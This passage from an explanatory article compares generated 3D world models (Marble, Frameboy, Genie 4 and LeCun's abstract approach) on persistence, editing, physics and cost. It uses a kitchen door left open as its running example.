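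Odyssey, another AI company, launched a similar API within days of the World API. eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment* describes Odyssey's model, Odyssey-2 Pro, which streamed 720p video at 22 frames a second. A user could type "a kitten appears" and a kitten would appear in the running scene. Sessions lasted minutes, and Odyssey planned to extend them to hours and then days. It is unclear whether it has done so, though SiliconANGLE still listed Odyssey among World Labs' strong competitors in its report on Atlas.

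### Predicting neither pictures nor shapes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and the founder of AMI Labs, favours a third approach. He argues that a useful world model should predict an abstract summary of what comes next, because most details of a picture are unpredictable and irrelevant to a decision. A robot crossing a kitchen needs to know that the door is open, but not how the light will fall on the wood grain. In outline:

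zₜ = f(oₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, aₜ)

The function f compresses an observation into a summary z, and g predicts the next summary from the current one and an action. A robot can try several actions in g and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. This fits SiliconANGLE's description of AMI Labs as focused on "physical planning architectures".

The approach has a good historical claim to be called a world model, because Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system also compressed each frame into a short list of numbers and learned to predict the next list. But it is a poor substitute for the World API, because it produces lists of numbers and a film-maker needs a scene to look around in.

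### A door left open

Suppose a user opens a kitchen door, goes out into the garden and comes back. The door should still be open.

In a Marble kitchen, the developer first has to cut the door out of the scene, fill the gap behind it, add a hinge and remove the closed door from the collider. After that, the program needs to store only the door's angle. If the angle is 90 degrees when the user leaves, it will still be 90 degrees a minute or a year later. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) makes a similar point about game engines, which don't have to invent whether a locked door is still locked.

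The likely failures in Marble appear early and are fairly easy to find. For example, there may be a hole where the door used to be, or the developer may move the door's splats but forget the collider, so the user walks into an invisible closed door.

In Genie 4, the user may be able to open the door immediately and hear it creak. Keeping the door open for when the user returns is harder. Genie 4 generates frames from a rolling window of recent material, as 凤凰网 reports, and doesn't build a lasting 3D scene, so it has to infer from what it generated earlier that the door was open.

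Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's visual memory went back up to one minute, or 1,440 frames. In a model with the same limit, a user who returned after 25 seconds would probably find the door open. After 75 seconds, the last view of the door would have dropped out of memory, and the model would have to generate a believable door, which might be shut or a different colour.

A user of Genie 4 might not get that far. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of around one minute of continuous interaction, although 虎嗅网, citing The Verge, reported up to two minutes at launch. Google DeepMind also warns that objects can change or drift, especially in longer runs or after several complex edits. Nobody can re-enter a session once it ends. A developer could start a new session from a saved picture of the open door, but the model would generate everything outside the picture again.

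Earlier systems retained their worlds for much less time. Willison (2024) recalled in *Genie 2* that Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft, created a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2 could retain places out of view and keep a world consistent for up to a minute. Two generations later, the pictures are better and the worlds have sound, but the sessions are hardly longer.

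Popular AI collected viewers' reports of changes in Google's launch footage for Genie 4. In one clip, a castle tower turns from square to round over about 11 seconds, and in another, a helmet appears on a motorcyclist. These examples show that the problem remains, but not how often it occurs. Popular AI cautions that the examples don't prove Genie 4 has no internal map of the scene.

An abstract model has to record that the door is open but can discard its colour. It fails if it discards a detail that matters, such as the door being open only 20 cm, which is too narrow for the robot. With no picture to check, the developer might not discover the mistake until the robot hits the door.

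### What lasts and what it costs

The table compares a standard Marble world made from text with a Genie 4 session.

| | Marble world | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | As long as the customer keeps the files | About a minute, with no way to re-enter |
| Editing | In 3D software | By typing while the world runs |
| Export | Splats, meshes and a panorama | 720p video with sound, but no 3D scene |
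| Physical response | None until other software supplies it | Generated with the picture |
| Price | $1.26 once | About $6.05 a minute |

Genie 4 responds to far more actions, but its responses may be wrong. Popular AI notes that Google's launch examples show plausible physics but no repeatable test against measured results. A watermelon that bursts convincingly in one clip might burst differently the next time. A physics engine attached to a Marble scene can produce the same result each time, though that result will be wrong if the developer gave objects the wrong weights or the collider has the wrong shape.

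The difference in price grows with the audience. For the price of one Marble world, a customer gets about 12 seconds of Genie 4. If 1,000 people each spent a minute in the same kitchen, Genie 4 would cost about $6,050. The Marble kitchen would still cost $1.26, plus file hosting, because each visitor's device draws it. Google also limits customers to two, five or ten simultaneous sessions, depending on their payment tier, according to 凤凰网.

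However, the $1.26 doesn't include paying a programmer to make the door work. If that job costs $1,000, the same money buys about 165 minutes of Genie 4, where the door may open without any programming. Genie 4 could be cheaper for a prototype that a dozen people will try, while a stored scene makes more sense for a popular game.

### How Frameboy narrows the divide

World Labs also generates worlds frame by frame. On November 5, 2026, it released a research preview called Frameboy, which runs a faster variant of Atlas on cloud computers and sends the frames to a browser. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) reports a top speed of 15 frames a second. The user controls the camera, and Atlas generates each view as needed.

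Frameboy develops an idea from the Real-Time Frame Model of October 2025. That model ran on a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, according to World Labs' *RTFM* (2025). It was mainly good at filling in views between existing pictures. Atlas is much larger and can start from one image or a caption.

Eight months after *3D as code* criticised frame-by-frame generation, World Labs released Frameboy, which uses that method. Frameboy avoids part of the criticism because its world doesn't exist only as temporary values inside a network. Atlas works from a collection of pictures with known camera positions, which users can build in Viewfinder before exploring the result live. If they leave the kitchen and return, Atlas can use the saved pictures of it as well as the latest frames.

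This weakens the claim that a lasting world has to be a 3D file. The same pictures can feed a live stream or, in a separate step, be converted into splats that other software can use. But errors can still occur wherever the pictures leave gaps, and a physics engine can't use a collection of pictures directly.

Frameboy does much less to settle the argument about actions. Its controls only move the camera, so a user still can't push the door open. It also lacks one of Marble's main advantages, because it needs a powerful cloud computer for as long as someone is viewing the scene. World Labs says this is "not cheap" compared with drawing a scene locally, but doesn't give a price.

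Google has moved towards a hybrid from the other direction, by adding Gemini's planning to Genie. Gradient Flow's *The World Model Minefield* predicts that the next systems will keep a structured state, possibly a plain 3D model, and use a neural network to draw it. World Labs makes a similar prediction in *3D as code*. Such a hybrid would suit the kitchen door well, because ordinary software would store the door's angle and the network would draw the hinges, the moving shadow and the garden beyond.

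### Which part is about words

Whether Marble is a world model depends on the definition, so no experiment can settle it. Marble qualifies if a world model only has to represent a place in 3D, but not if it must predict the results of actions such as pushing a door. World Labs uses the term broadly, which can mislead a buyer who expects a generated kitchen to respond to actions.

The disagreement about what will work can be tested. Google is betting that a model trained largely on video can learn to keep track of a world and make it behave properly. World Labs is betting that people and machines will continue to need an explicit 3D scene, even if neural networks generate and draw much of it. LeCun's approach could control robots better than either of these without producing output that people would want to view.

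Popular AI suggests placing an object behind a wall, moving away, returning to check whether it is still there, and counting the failures over many runs. Researchers could test the door the same way by opening it in 100 different kitchens, returning after ten seconds, a minute and ten minutes, and counting how many doors were still open. They would also need to record how much work it took to make each door openable, or the test would favour stored scenes.

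For now, a stored scene is better for a place that has to last or that many people will share, and Genie 4 is better for a brief scene that has to react in ways nobody programmed. An hour of Genie 4 would cost about $363 per user at November's price, though sessions can't last that long. Frame-by-frame models will have to become much cheaper and more consistent before they can replace stored scenes in ordinary games.
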